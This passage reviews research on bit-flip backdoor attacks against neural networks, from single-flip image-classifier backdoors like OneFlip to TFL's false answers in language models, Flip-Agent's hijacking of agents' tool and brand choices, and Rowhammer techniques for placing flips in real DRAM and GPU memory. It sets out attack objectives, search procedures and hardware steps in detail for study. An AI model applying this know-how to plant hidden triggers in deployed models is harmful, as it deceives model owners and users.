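Li and colleagues tested OneFlip on four image datasets, using a different network for each. GTSRB contains German traffic signs in 43 classes, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The results are averages over five trials and all target classes. The last column gives their results for an attack that changes no weights.

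| Images | Network | Accuracy lost (points) | Success, flip and trigger | Trigger alone | Flip alone | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.01 | 99.96% | 14.26% | 10.24% | 44.15% |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 0.16 | 99.35% | 4.57% | 3.27% | 28.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 0.05 | 99.93% | 1.36% | 1.27% | 34.38% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B-16 (a vision transformer) | 0.003 | 99.33% | 0.65% | 0.11% | 56.28% |

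The success rate averaged 99.6%, and accuracy fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points. TrojViT used about a hundred flips, but the result for the vision transformer suggests that the architecture itself did not require so many.

The CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of only 87.45%, which is low for a ResNet-18, and a poorly trained network might be easier to attack. Li and colleagues repeated the test with a version of the network adapted to small pictures, which reached 94.46% clean accuracy, and the attack still succeeded 99.93% of the time. The attacker's 1,024 images for CIFAR-10 also came from the same 10,000 test images that Li and colleagues used to measure success, but this overlap makes practically no difference. A success rate of 99.96% means about four failures, and even if all four occurred among the other 8,976 images, the rate for those images would still round to 99.96%.

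The selection of pairs matters more. The 99.6% average covers only pairs that had already scored perfectly on the attacker's sample, so it is not the chance that a randomly chosen eligible weight will work. It is the relevant figure for an attacker who can choose freely among those pairs. But a real attacker also needs a memory cell that flips at the right position, and a match is easier to find when there are more pairs. Li and colleagues report the number of eligible weights (789 for CIFAR-10), but not how many survived both filters.

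Their comparison with TBT also needs care. They adapted TBT to 32-bit weights and found that it needed 2,051 flips on CIFAR-10, probably more because of the number format than because of TBT's choice of weights. When gradient descent changes a floating-point number even slightly, about half of its 23 mantissa bits change. TBT usually adjusts 150 weights, which would take well over 1,500 flips, most of them with almost no effect on the network. A better comparison is DeepVenom, a 2024 method for full-precision networks that flips bits while the owner is fine-tuning the model (training an existing model further). In Li and colleagues' tests, DeepVenom needed 21 to 39 flips on average and reached success rates of about 97%.

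OneFlip's preparation was also faster, taking 24 minutes for CIFAR-10 compared with four hours for the adapted TBT. For ImageNet, OneFlip took three days because the last layer has many more weights to check and each test takes longer with a larger network and larger pictures.

### How much the single flip contributes

Li and colleagues tested each part of the attack without the other. On CIFAR-10, the flip alone had a success rate of 10.24%, close to the 10% expected from an attack with no effect, and the trigger alone had a rate of 14.26%. Together they reached 99.96%. The pattern was the same on the other three datasets, where neither part reached 5% by itself.

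This agrees with the inequality above. Without the flip, the trigger raises feature j just as much, but the network assigns the images to whichever class has the largest weight from that feature, which is seldom the class the attacker wants.

The CIFAR-10 figure is somewhat uncertain. Li and colleagues describe the rates in this test as averages over all weights that passed the accuracy filter. Yet the rates for flip and trigger together are the same as in their main results, which include only pairs with a perfect score. A pair is more likely to get a perfect score if its trigger already favours the target class, so the trigger-only rate of the surviving pairs may be somewhat higher than 14%. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the average trigger-only rates are around 1%, so only a very small share of pairs can have had a high rate.

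The trigger-only rate still doesn't show what an attacker could do without any flips, because OneFlip's triggers are not designed for the unaltered network. To measure that, Li and colleagues used a targeted universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that can be added to any input to push an unaltered network towards a chosen class. They optimised it on the same number of clean images, 1,024, and averaged the results over all classes. It succeeded on 44% of CIFAR-10 images, 29% of traffic signs, 34% of CIFAR-100 images and 56% of ImageNet images. By this comparison, the flip raises the success rate by between 43 and 71 percentage points, which is a large gain but smaller than the trigger-only rates suggest.

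A universal perturbation's success depends on how strong it is allowed to be, and Li and colleagues don't give the limit they used. If their perturbations were fainter than OneFlip's triggers, the comparison favours OneFlip. HPT's noise and pixel movements achieved 90.9% on CIFAR-10 without any bit flips, so 44% is not an upper limit. The two figures are not directly comparable, though, because the HPT test used a different network, only one target class and two kinds of change rather than one. A fair test would give both attacks the same network, target classes and limit on how much they may change the picture.

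The following table puts the published results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 side by side. The networks differ slightly in their original accuracy.

| Method | Weight format | Flips | Clean accuracy, before and after | Success without flips | Success with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT, fewer flips | 8-bit | 84 | 91.9%, 82.3% | not reported | 91.9% |
| TBT, better accuracy | 8-bit | 413 | 91.9%, 89.1% | not reported | 93.2% |
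| ProFlip | 8-bit | 12 | 93.1%, 90.3% | 51.0% | 97.9% |
| HPT | 8-bit | 12 | 94.8%, 94.7% | 90.9% (trigger made to work alone) | 94.1% |
| OneFlip | 32-bit | 1 | 87.45%, 87.44% | 14.3% | 99.96% |

OneFlip flips the fewest bits and has the largest difference between the last two columns, but its trigger is less restricted than the patches in TBT and ProFlip because the mask can cover the whole image. Some of its advantage over them may come from the less restricted trigger rather than from choosing the bit first. Li and colleagues did not test the two changes separately.

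### One flip in an 8-bit model

OneFlip depends on the exponent of a floating-point number, which an 8-bit integer doesn't have. Li, Luo and Zeng, who also worked on OneFlip, introduced a counterpart for quantised models, SOLEFLIP, in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025). Like OneFlip, it selects a weight first and then generates a trigger. In tests on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet with several architectures, including a vision transformer, its average success rate was 98.9% and the average loss of accuracy was 0.0%.

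OneFlip's inequality only requires a weight that is clearly larger than the others from the same feature, so the limited change from flipping a bit in an 8-bit weight can be enough. Li, Luo and Zeng specify that the chosen bit must change from 0 to 1. In the earlier example, flipping the second-highest bit this way raised an 8-bit weight from 0.05 to 0.69. If the weights from that feature to the other classes are around 0.1 or 0.2, the target class gets a decisive lead once a trigger has made the feature active enough.

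ProFlip had already come close to this result, reaching a 96.9% success rate for one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with four flips in a single 8-bit weight. The limited range of 8-bit weights can therefore explain only part of TBT's high flip count. TBT also spread the change over dozens of weights when one would have been enough.

### What the experiments leave untested

All of these attacks target image classifiers, and most of the tests used 32-by-32-pixel images, with ImageNet the main exception. None of the experiments covers a language model, which outputs a sequence of words instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. An attacker can look for the weight that leads to a target class, but there is no direct equivalent for a whole answer. The traffic sign test uses pictures that each show a single sign, whereas a driving system would first have to find the sign in a wider view and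 would normally see it in many successive frames.

These attacks also require white-box access. In *Tossing in the Dark*, Wang, Tang and colleagues study run-time backdoors in "gray-box" networks, which the attacker knows only in part. Partial knowledge would be a serious obstacle for OneFlip, because the attacker has to know the exponent bits of the chosen weight and needs the rest of the network to compute the trigger. The flip counts also exclude collateral flips, which Roy and colleagues regard as the main reason such attacks are unreliable on real memory.

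The researchers added their triggers digitally, by changing pixel values. An attacker who can only place an object in front of a camera has much less control, since distance, angle, lighting and blur all change the pattern before it reaches the network. Chen and colleagues chose a square patch partly because someone could physically apply it, but they tested it only in software. A faint pattern over the whole picture, as in HPT, would be harder still to produce in a real scene. Mild blurring also weakens it. When Bai and colleagues averaged each pixel with its neighbours, HPT's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.1% to 64.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.7% to 89.9%.

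## Failures tied to a class, a single input or a prompt

An attacker doesn't need to put a trigger in front of a camera if the target already exists, such as all pictures of hens, one particular photograph, or a question that users are likely to ask, but then the attacker can no longer shape the input to suit a weight. Researchers developed the main methods for image classifiers between 2020 and 2023. These attacks are now mostly of historical interest, but the attacks on language models that followed in 2026 build on their search methods.

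### Sending one class to another

*T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) describes three versions of an attack on 8-bit classifiers. The first makes the classifier assign every input to a chosen class. The second redirects inputs from one source class to a target class and ignores the effect on other classes. The third, called "stealthy", does the same but also tries to keep the other classes correctly classified. In the general optimisation problem, the stealthy version puts images of the source class in D₁ with the target's label, puts images of the other classes in D₂, and gives both parts equal weight.

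The attacker picks the flips one at a time. At each step, the attacker computes how steeply the loss changes with each bit and takes the most promising bit in each layer. The attacker then tests these candidates separately on a copy of the network and keeps the one that lowers the loss most. The attacker recomputes the gradients after every flip, so each choice accounts for earlier flips but not later ones. In the stealthy attacks on two CIFAR-10 networks, all the bits chosen this way were in the last layer.

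In the best-known example, an average of 27 bit flips in an 8-bit ResNet-18 for ImageNet made the network classify every hen in the test as a goose. Accuracy over all 1,000 classes fell from 69.2% to 59.5%. Hens make up only 50 of the 50,000 test images, so misclassifying all of them can lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Almost all of the drop therefore came from classes the attacker meant to leave alone, and calling the attack "stealthy" is an overstatement. The success rate was also measured on only 25 hens, because the other 25 were used to search for the bits to flip.

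Ignoring the other classes reduced the attack to 17 flips but left accuracy at 32%. In MobileNet-V2, which has about a fifth as many weights as ResNet-18, accuracy fell from 72% to 34% even with a search designed to protect the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the stealthy attack on ResNet-20 succeeded more than 97% of the time for every pair of classes, usually with fewer than ten flips, but accuracy on the other classes fell from 92% to between 31% and 88%, depending on the pair. Rakin and colleagues suggest that a small network has less capacity to meet both aims with a few flips.

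### One chosen image

The single-image attack of Bai and colleagues does much less damage on ImageNet, partly because it alters only the last-layer weights for two classes, the image's correct class s and the target class t. ResNet-18 has 512 features before its last layer, so at 8 bits per weight the attacker searches 2 × 512 × 8 = 8,192 bits rather than tens of millions.

Let zₛ and zₜ be the two classes' logits for the chosen image after the flips, and let m be the highest logit of any class other than s before them. The loss for the image is

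max(m − zₜ + δ, 0) + max(zₛ − m + δ, 0),

where δ is a safety margin. The loss reaches zero when the target's logit is at least δ above m and the correct class's logit is at least δ below it. All the other classes keep their old logits, none of which exceeds m, so the target wins. The attacker adds the usual loss on a sample of ordinary images (512 for ImageNet) and limits the number of flips to k.

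This is a binary integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns can only be 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues relax it with the cube and sphere described earlier and solve the new problem with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which handles difficult conditions separately by giving each its own copy of the unknowns. Each round has three steps:

1. Correct the copies. In the cube's copy, any entry below 0 becomes 0 and any entry above 1 becomes 1. The sphere's copy moves straight towards or away from the cube's centre until it lies on the sphere.
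2. Adjust the main list by gradient descent to lower the loss, with penalties for differing from the copies and for exceeding k flips.
3. Raise the penalties where the list and its copies still disagree.

An example with two bits shows why this leads to zeros and ones. The cube is then a square and the sphere a circle through its corners. Moving the list (0.9, 0.2) out to the circle gives about (1.07, 0.08), and cutting it back to the square gives (1, 0.08). Repeating the two corrections brings it closer and closer to the corner (1, 0). In the full method, the loss also changes the list and influences which corner it reaches. Bai and colleagues note that convergence isn't guaranteed, because gradient descent solves the second step only approximately, but the method converged in their experiments.

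The attack targeted 1,000 images one at a time. On the ImageNet ResNet-18, it always succeeded, using an average of 7.37 flips, and accuracy on other images fell only from 69.50% to 69.41%. An adapted version of T-BFA's step-by-step search needed about 25 flips and succeeded for 79% of the images. Accuracy fell more on CIFAR-10, from 92.2% to 88.2% with an average of 5.6 flips, probably because the two altered classes make up a fifth of CIFAR-10 but only 0.2% of ImageNet.

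The number of flips an attack needs depends on the network as well as the method, so the low counts don't carry over to every network. In *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (2023), Dong, Qiu and colleagues ran Bai and colleagues' attack on a different CIFAR-10 network, where it took 73 flips on average and succeeded for 97% of images. On a ResNet-34 for ImageNet, it took about seven flips, close to the original result.

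### Preparing a model for a later flip

Dong and colleagues' training-assisted attack (TBA) lets the attacker take part in training, which other attacks usually rule out. The attacker is an insider on a development team or publishes a model for others to download. The model works normally when the victim receives it and classifies the chosen image correctly, but flipping one bit makes it misclassify that image.

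To produce such a model, the attacker searches for two sets of weights at once, one to release and one to reach after the flip. Both must classify ordinary images accurately but disagree about the chosen image. The objective also penalises the number of bits in which they differ. The attacker improves the two sets in turn, using the same cube and sphere.

With TBA, the attacker still changes almost as many bits in total, but changes most of them before releasing the model. On an 8-bit VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, attacking the original model directly took about 12 bit flips. With TBA, the attacker changed about 11 bits before release and one afterwards. Accuracy fell from 93.6% in the original model to 92.4% in the released one, then to 89.0% after the final flip. Targeting four images at once took six flips after release and left accuracy at 76%.

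The table below compares the three methods on 8-bit networks. For TBA, the flip count includes only flips made after release, and the accuracy before the attack is the original model's.

| Method | Target | Network and images | Flips | Success | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-BFA (2020) | hens, to "goose" | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 27.3 | 100% | 69.2%, 59.5% |
| Bai and colleagues (2021) | one image | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 7.4 | 100% | 69.5%, 69.4% |
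| Bai and colleagues (2021) | one image | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 100% | 92.2%, 88.2% |
| TBA (2023) | one image | ResNet-34, ImageNet | 1.02 | 99.5% | 73.1%, 72.9% |
| TBA (2023) | one image | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.17 | 100% | 95.4%, 92.1% |

If the new owner of a prepared model trains it further, the planned flip often stops working. After fine-tuning on 128 images, it still worked in only about 30% of cases. However, an attacker who could read the new weights could search again for bits to flip. Dong and colleagues found that Bai and colleagues' method then needed about 3.5 flips on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 instead of 73.

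### From labels to open-ended text

*TrojBits* (Al Ghanim, Santriaji and colleagues, 2023), an early attack on language models, avoided the problem of open-ended text by targeting models that only choose a label. These were versions of BERT and XLNet that classify texts by sentiment, offensiveness or news topic. The trigger is a rare string such as "cf". A language model first looks up each token (a word or piece of a word) in a table with one row of numbers per token. If the attacker changes only the row for "cf", the output for texts without "cf" stays exactly the same, because the model never uses that row. The attack altered 64 of 116 million parameters with 90 bit flips.

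A language model is harder to steer than a classifier because it produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SilentStriker*, point out that an attacker can write a classifier's target class directly into the loss, which is harder to do for a language model because its answers vary in length and wording. The usual tools for comparing the meanings of two answers are difficult to use in the loss because they involve steps that gradients can't pass through.

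One attack targets only the words that carry an answer's content, flipping bits in the model's stored weights to make those words less likely. For a question about the world's tallest mountain, they include "Everest", "Nepal" and "Himalayas". A second term in the loss keeps the answers fluent by keeping their perplexity low. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. In an 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B, 50 flips reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 65.7% to 7.6%. GPT-4o rated the naturalness of the answers at 61 out of 100, compared with 66 before the attack.

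A model altered by SilentStriker produces normal-looking output but fails on most questions, so anyone who knows the right answers would notice. SilentStriker is not a backdoor, because a backdoored model still answers other questions correctly. An earlier method, GenBFA, reduced accuracy to zero and produced gibberish.

### False answers to chosen questions

In TFL, the 2026 attack in which a model names the wrong first president, Guo and colleagues aim for selectivity. Like Xu and colleagues, they build the loss from content words, but they raise the probability of the words they want instead of lowering the probability of the right ones. The attacker writes out the false answer and marks its keywords, for example "William Henry Harrison". The loss is

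L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ),

where y₁ to yₙ are the keyword tokens and p(yᵢ) is the probability that the model gives each one at its place in the answer. The other words don't count, which leaves the model free to phrase the rest as it normally would.

The attacker searches for one flip at a time, up to 50. The attacker ranks weights by the gradient multiplied by the largest change a single flip could make, but allows only flips that keep the weight within the range already found in its layer. This rules out the enormous values that come from flipping a high exponent bit. Without the range restriction, T-BFA's gradient ranking made the bfloat16 versions of all three tested models crash after the first flip. With it, gradient ranking worked but took 8 to 41 flips, compared with 4 to 13 for Guo and colleagues' own ranking.

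The attacker then tries the 100 best candidates and scores each as the relative fall in L minus the relative loss of performance on unrelated material. For two of the models, this material is MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Guo and colleagues write that the attacker picks the candidate with the lowest score, but this appears to be a mistake, because their formula gives the best candidate the highest score.

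They tested three models, each in an 8-bit and a bfloat16 version, and changed the answers to two questions, about the first president and the highest mountain. They flipped bits only in the last layer, which turns the model's internal features into one logit per token. The table gives the number of bit flips needed to produce both false answers and the altered models' scores on DROP (reading comprehension), GSM8K (mathematics) and TriviaQA (factual knowledge). Each cell lists the 8-bit result first.

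| Model | Flips | DROP | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13, 14 | 56%, 54% | 65%, 75% | 36%, 37% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4, 3 | 76%, 71% | 81%, 85% | 48%, 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7, 7 | 62%, 67% | 65%, 68% | 52%, 51% |

The comparison between number formats is unreliable for Qwen3, because the results listed here as 8-bit appear elsewhere in the paper as bfloat16.

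A more serious gap is that Guo and colleagues don't report how the models performed before the attack, so their claim of little damage to unrelated questions is hard to check. Xu and colleagues give figures for all three unaltered models, including 49% on DROP, 66% on GSM8K and 75% on TriviaQA for the 8-bit Llama. By this comparison, the attack didn't affect Llama's mathematics but roughly halved its accuracy on factual questions, the type it targeted, from 75% to 36%. DeepSeek's result on GSM8K was 83% before the attack and 65% after it. The two groups probably ran the tests somewhat differently, since Llama's DROP result is better after the attack, an improvement the flips are unlikely to have caused. Still, Llama's loss on factual questions is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that TFL is less selective than Guo and colleagues describe.

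The number of flips needed also depends on how plausible the false answer is. In the unaltered Llama, "George" had a logit of 26.4 at the start of the president's name, "John" had 17.4, and "S", the first token of the invented answer "Sakiko", had 10.25. The flips therefore have to close a gap of 9 points for John Adams and 16 for Sakiko. In Qwen3, one flip was enough for William Henry Harrison, while Sakiko took eight. Replacing both answers with implausible ones took 32 flips, and the altered model did worse on all three tests, scoring 32% on TriviaQA instead of 48%.

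These results show roughly how much harder selective failure is to cause than sabotage. SBFA, an earlier attack from the same group, reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on most of these tests to nearly zero with one flip. TFL can also change one plausible answer with one flip, so the difficulty lies more in limiting side effects than in the number of flips. When Guo and colleagues let the search use every layer of Llama, four flips produced both false answers, but the model solved none of the GSM8K problems. In DeepSeek, a search through all layers that did not account for unrelated material failed to produce the false answers within 50 flips and left accuracy on TriviaQA at 3%. With only two target questions, it is unclear how well the method would work on others.

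### Agents that call tools

An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in stages, calling outside tools such as search engines or shops and reading what they return. *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Flip-Agent that can interfere with an agent at two points.

Bit flips in an agent's weights can change its final answer or its choice of tool. In the first case, the agent might recommend a particular brand whenever the word "sneakers" comes up. The attacker doesn't have to add this trigger, because it occurs naturally in the user's request or in a tool's results. In the second case, the agent might always search one shopping site when several would do, while its final recommendation stays the same. A user who checks only the answer would see nothing wrong, though the chosen site would gain traffic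 and could collect data about the queries.

Both attacks change the model's output at a single stage, because later stages build on that output. The loss raises the probability of the attacker's chosen words when the trigger is present and keeps the output on other inputs close to the original. An added term makes the model attend more to the trigger, which is easy to miss in a long text. Another keeps the rest of the output in its usual format, since a malformed output could disrupt the next stage.

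With at most 50 bit flips in 8-bit models, Flip-Agent succeeded more than 90% of the time when the trigger was in the user's request. For the choice of tool, the success rate ranged from about two thirds to 100% across six models. Triggers inside intermediate results worked less well, succeeding roughly 20% to 60% of the time in five of the six models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the length of those inputs, which in one model could be more than seven times as long as the request. On requests without the trigger, the altered agents usually gave the same final answer as the originals.

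This success is probably due in part to the task, since choosing a brand or a tool from a list is close to classification and so easier for the attacker than controlling open-ended text. The results also lack a trigger-only rate, which here would be how often the unaltered agent already picks the attacker's brand or tool. In one model, TBT's success rate for brands was 0% with the same limit on flips, which suggests that the unaltered rate was low.

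### What one flip does across many inputs

Most single-bit flips that harm a language model aren't selective, but the harm takes different forms. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, from November 2026, compares these forms in Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. For each model, the researchers took the top 64 bits from each of five published ranking methods. They simulated each flip separately and restored the weights before the next one. The researchers did not choose any of the flips to produce a particular output.

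The results varied widely between ranking methods and models. One method, AttentionBreaker, found 62 bits in Mistral that each reduced accuracy on MMLU by at least half when flipped, but none in Gemma that reduced it by even a tenth. The researchers also recorded how often a model gave its most common output. If more than half of all questions receive the same output, the output is largely independent of the question. A backdoor, by contrast, changes the output in response to a particular trigger.

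The loss of accuracy was often a poor guide to whether the model repeated one output. Among the 64 bits that another method chose in Llama, at least 14 made one output dominate while accuracy fell by less than a tenth. That output was usually the letter A, a valid answer to a multiple-choice question. In Mistral, the same method found at least 31 bits that reduced accuracy by half or more without making any output dominant. Average accuracy can therefore change little even when a model keeps giving the same answer, and a large drop doesn't show whether the wrong answers have anything in common.

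Accuracy has a further weakness as a measure of damage. The unaltered Llama answered 47.1% of the MMLU questions correctly, and guessing among four options would give about 25%, so a model reduced to pure guessing would have lost only 47% of its accuracy. Of AttentionBreaker's 64 flips in Llama, 63 removed between 10% and 50% of its accuracy. But 61 of the 64 raised perplexity from about 8 to over 1,000, and after 60 of them the model's preferred output was not A, B, C or D on at least 90% of questions. The accuracy figures must come from comparing the scores of the four letters alone, because a model that so rarely answered with a letter could not otherwise keep half its accuracy.

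The damage was easier to see in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures and are often built around an existing language model. The researchers flipped bits at the same positions in nine such models without searching for new ones. In the three built on Llama, each of AttentionBreaker's 64 flips cut accuracy by at least half. These models had to write their own short answers, so guessing could not raise their scores in the same way. Most of the flips also made a single output dominate, often a line break or the marker that ends a text.

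## Changing the bits in real memory

An attacker's search for a backdoor produces a list of bits to flip. On a real memory chip, most of those bits will never flip, and the few that do flip take other nearby bits with them. When researchers moved from simulation to hardware, they found that most earlier designs stopped working. Backdoors became reliable only when the search accounted for the particular chip.

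### Which cells flip, and in which direction

Rowhammer flips only those cells that lose too much charge before the next refresh. How much a cell loses depends on how well it holds charge and on the exact shape of its transistor, and most cells keep enough to avoid flipping. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) hammered 128 megabytes of DDR3, an older generation of memory, and flipped 381,962 cells, or 0.036% of the total.

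A weak cell flips in only one direction, because hammering only drains a cell's charge. In some parts of a chip, a charged cell stands for 1, so hammering can only turn a 1 into a 0. In other parts, a charged cell stands for 0, so hammering can only turn a 0 into a 1. Tol and colleagues found the two directions about equally common, so about half of the weak cells are useless for any particular flip.

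Chips also differ in how many bits flip. Tol and colleagues list averages for 20 chips, ranging from about one flip per memory page to 109. Even identical chips from one manufacturer have different patterns of flips, and Roy and colleagues note that the pattern can identify an individual chip. On any one chip, the flips vary at first but settle into a fairly stable set under sustained hammering, so an attacker can map the weak cells in advance. Mapping 128 megabytes took Tol and colleagues 94 minutes, and the map works only on that machine.

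The attacker must also get the target bit stored in a weak cell. The model file fixes the position of a weight within its page, and the chip fixes the position of a weak cell within a page of memory. The attacker can't change either, but the operating system can put any page of data into any free page of memory. The attacker therefore has to find a page of memory with a weak cell that is at the target bit's position and flips in the right direction, then get the operating system to put the target page there. Published attacks do this by exploiting predictable patterns in how operating systems reuse memory. An attacker who couldn't influence the placement would change arbitrary weights, which might damage the model but would hardly ever produce a working backdoor.

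### One flip per page

A little probability shows how restrictive this is. Suppose a page of S bits has n weak cells that flip in the right direction, and the attacker has mapped N pages. The chance that at least one of them has weak cells at all of k chosen positions is about

1 − (1 − (n/S)ᵏ)ᴺ.

A page has 32,768 bits, and 128 megabytes contains 32,768 pages. Tol and colleagues set n to 34 and found that a match for one position was practically certain, while the chance was 3% for two positions and 0.003% for three. These figures are too high, because their own count implies an average of about 12 weak cells per page, and only about half of those flip in the right direction. With n at 6, the chance is still above 99% for one position but only about 0.1% for two. This strengthens the conclusion that an attacker can realistically choose only one bit per page.

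Most of the earlier backdoors break this rule because they concentrate their flips. In the small CIFAR-10 classifiers that Tol and colleagues tested, the whole last layer fits on one page, and TBT makes all its changes there. With all 44 flips in its design, TBT had a success rate of 95.4% on an 8-bit ResNet-20. Only one of those flips was possible in real memory, and the success rate fell to 4.7%. An attacker who retrained the whole network with a backdoor and then tried to make the same changes in memory would have needed 172,891 flips. Only 33 were possible, and the backdoor succeeded 2.6% of the time.

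The method in *Don't Knock* spreads the changes out. It divides the network's weights into as many groups as there will be flips, with at least one full page in each group, and picks the weight with the steepest gradient in each. It then adjusts these weights and the trigger together. At intervals it cuts every change back to a single bit by keeping only the highest bit that differs. For example, if the adjustment turns 1101 into 1010, three bits differ, and the method flips only the highest, giving 1001. This temporarily weakens the attack, but further adjustment restores most of its effectiveness.

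For ResNet-20, the finished design used ten bit flips and had a success rate of 94.6% and a clean accuracy of 91.2%, compared with 91.8% for the original network. On DDR4 memory, the success rate was 92.7% and clean accuracy was 89.0%. The paper's introduction gives the first pair of figures as the hardware result, but its detailed results assign them to the design. Tol and colleagues call their attack the first backdoor attack carried out from start to finish on real hardware. They reduced accidental flips to about four per targeted page by hammering less intensely, and they argue that such flips do little harm in a quantised model.

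Larger networks needed many more flips. The attack on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet took 1,475, which raised the success rate to 96.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 76.1% to 68.9%. At roughly 0.4 seconds of hammering per flip, that attack would take about ten minutes, compared with four seconds for ResNet-20.

Tol and colleagues don't report how often their trigger works without any flips, but one of their comparisons suggests the rate could be substantial. On ResNet-18, TBT still succeeded 48% of the time when the memory could supply only one of its 95 flips. Either that flip was unusually effective or the trigger would have produced most of those successes without it.

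The experiment also shows that reloading a model removes a flipped bit only if the machine reads the weight file from disk again. Tol and colleagues altered the copy of the file that the operating system keeps in memory to speed up later reads. The operating system doesn't detect changes caused by a hardware fault, so a program that reopens the file gets the altered weights.

### Designing a backdoor for one chip

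*Don't Knock* selects the flips it needs and tolerates the others. *ROBBIN*, by Roy and colleagues, instead evaluates all the flips on a page together. For a given placement of a page of weights in a page of memory, the method adds up the estimated effects of every bit that would flip. These estimates are rough because flips interact, so the method then tries the most promising placements on a copy of the network and measures the results. It keeps the placement that raises the success rate most without pushing clean accuracy below a set minimum, and moves on to the next page of weights until the success rate reaches its target. If no placement helps, the method puts the page in memory without weak cells.

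Roy and colleagues tested this on a desktop computer with three eight-gigabyte DDR4 memory modules, from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. They mapped one gigabyte of each module, about 262,000 pages, and found weak cells in 7.1%, 36.7% and 60.9% of those pages, respectively. The success rate was about 90% on all three modules, for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 and for both 8-bit and 32-bit weights. Clean accuracy stayed above 83%, compared with 90% to 94% before the attack. It fell least for the 8-bit VGG-16, which averaged 91.4% after the attack, and more for the 8-bit ResNet-20, which averaged 85.4%.

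ROBBIN needs more flips than attacks designed on paper, but this matters little because hammering a page produces all of its flips together. The 8-bit ResNet-20 took 70 to 86 flips on 13 to 16 pages, and VGG-16 took 201 to 434 flips on 22 to 48 pages. The number of pages is a better measure of the attacker's effort, since each page has to be in the right place and takes time to hammer.

Collateral flips explain why the packages matter. Roy and colleagues also ran OneFlip, the attack that changes a single exponent bit, on the same modules. Finding a suitable weak cell is not the main difficulty. OneFlip's original CIFAR-10 network had 789 eligible weights, so roughly one in 42 weak cells of the right direction would match one of them. But the other weak cells on the page flip too. On ResNet-20, OneFlip worked well on the module with the fewest weak pages. On the other two, its success rates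 were 83.2% and 66.7%, with clean accuracy of 77.7% and 64.2%. VGG-16, which started at 93.3% clean accuracy, did worse:

| Module | Pages with weak cells | OneFlip's success rate on VGG-16 | Clean accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (SK Hynix) | 7.1% | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| B (Micron) | 36.7% | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| C (Samsung) | 60.9% | 70.1% | 66.7% |

A memory page holds 1,024 of the network's roughly 15 million 32-bit weights, so local damage was enough to ruin the model on module B. The number format makes this possible. One of each weight's 32 bits is its highest exponent bit, which is nearly always 0, so about one weak cell in 64 will turn an ordinary weight into an extremely large one. The chance of at least one such flip is about 15% on a page with ten collateral flips and about 80% on a page with 100. Module B did more damage than module C despite having fewer weak pages, which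 suggests that the position of the flips mattered more than their overall density.

It is unclear why VGG-16's losses are greater. Roy and colleagues say that each page contains more weights of a larger model, but this can't be right, because a page holds the same number of 32-bit weights whatever the size of the network.

Their replication of *Don't Knock* on 8-bit models also performed worse than the original. On ResNet-20, the success rate was between 83.1% and 87.0%, and clean accuracy averaged 80.4%. The replication used 45 to 50 pages where Tol and colleagues had used ten, so it may not have shown the attack at its best. The developers of a competing method made these comparisons, although they used the same memory maps, trigger size and trigger position throughout.

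### What the flips add to the trigger

ROBBIN's success rate of about 90% includes images that the trigger redirects without any change to memory. On ResNet-20, these were 62% of the total in the 8-bit model and 49% in the 32-bit one. Flipping bits on module B raised the rates to 95% and 90%. If the images already redirected stayed that way, the flips converted about 87% of the remaining images in the 8-bit model and 80% in the 32-bit one. The flips also lowered clean accuracy by about five or six points.

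The trigger-only rate also affects how to interpret some of the comparisons. Roy and colleagues tried simplified versions of ROBBIN, including one that ignored collateral flips when it matched pages. None could exceed a success rate of 50% without sacrificing clean accuracy. For the 32-bit ResNet-20, that is hardly better than the trigger alone. The replication of *Don't Knock* on VGG-16 had a success rate of about 63% on all three modules, although the number of flips ranged from 539 to 3,409. Because the success rate barely changed with the number of flips, it may be mostly due to the trigger, but this is a guess, since Roy and colleagues give no trigger-only rate for VGG-16.

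Roy and colleagues also tested a larger network, an 8-bit ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, ROBBIN succeeded 84.4% of the time and lowered clean accuracy from 90.9% to 87.3%. On ImageNet, they report a 97.7% success rate and a drop in accuracy from 88.8% to 84.9%. The initial 88.8% is surprisingly high, since other studies report 76% to 80% for this network, so the test may have differed from the usual one. They leave transformers and language models to future work.

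### Bit flips on graphics cards

Most large models run on graphics processors. Separate workstation and gaming cards use GDDR memory, while many data-centre processors use HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which stacks memory chips. The results for ordinary memory still matter for graphics processors built into the main chip, because they share that memory. They also matter for separate cards, because a flipped bit in the cached file would be copied to the card with the rest of the weights.

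In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first bit flips in the memory of a separate graphics card. They found eight across four banks (independent sections of the memory) of an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6. Testing took about 30 hours per bank, with error correction switched off. Whether a weak cell flipped depended partly on the data stored around it, so a map of flips made with test patterns may not exactly predict which bits will flip in real weights.

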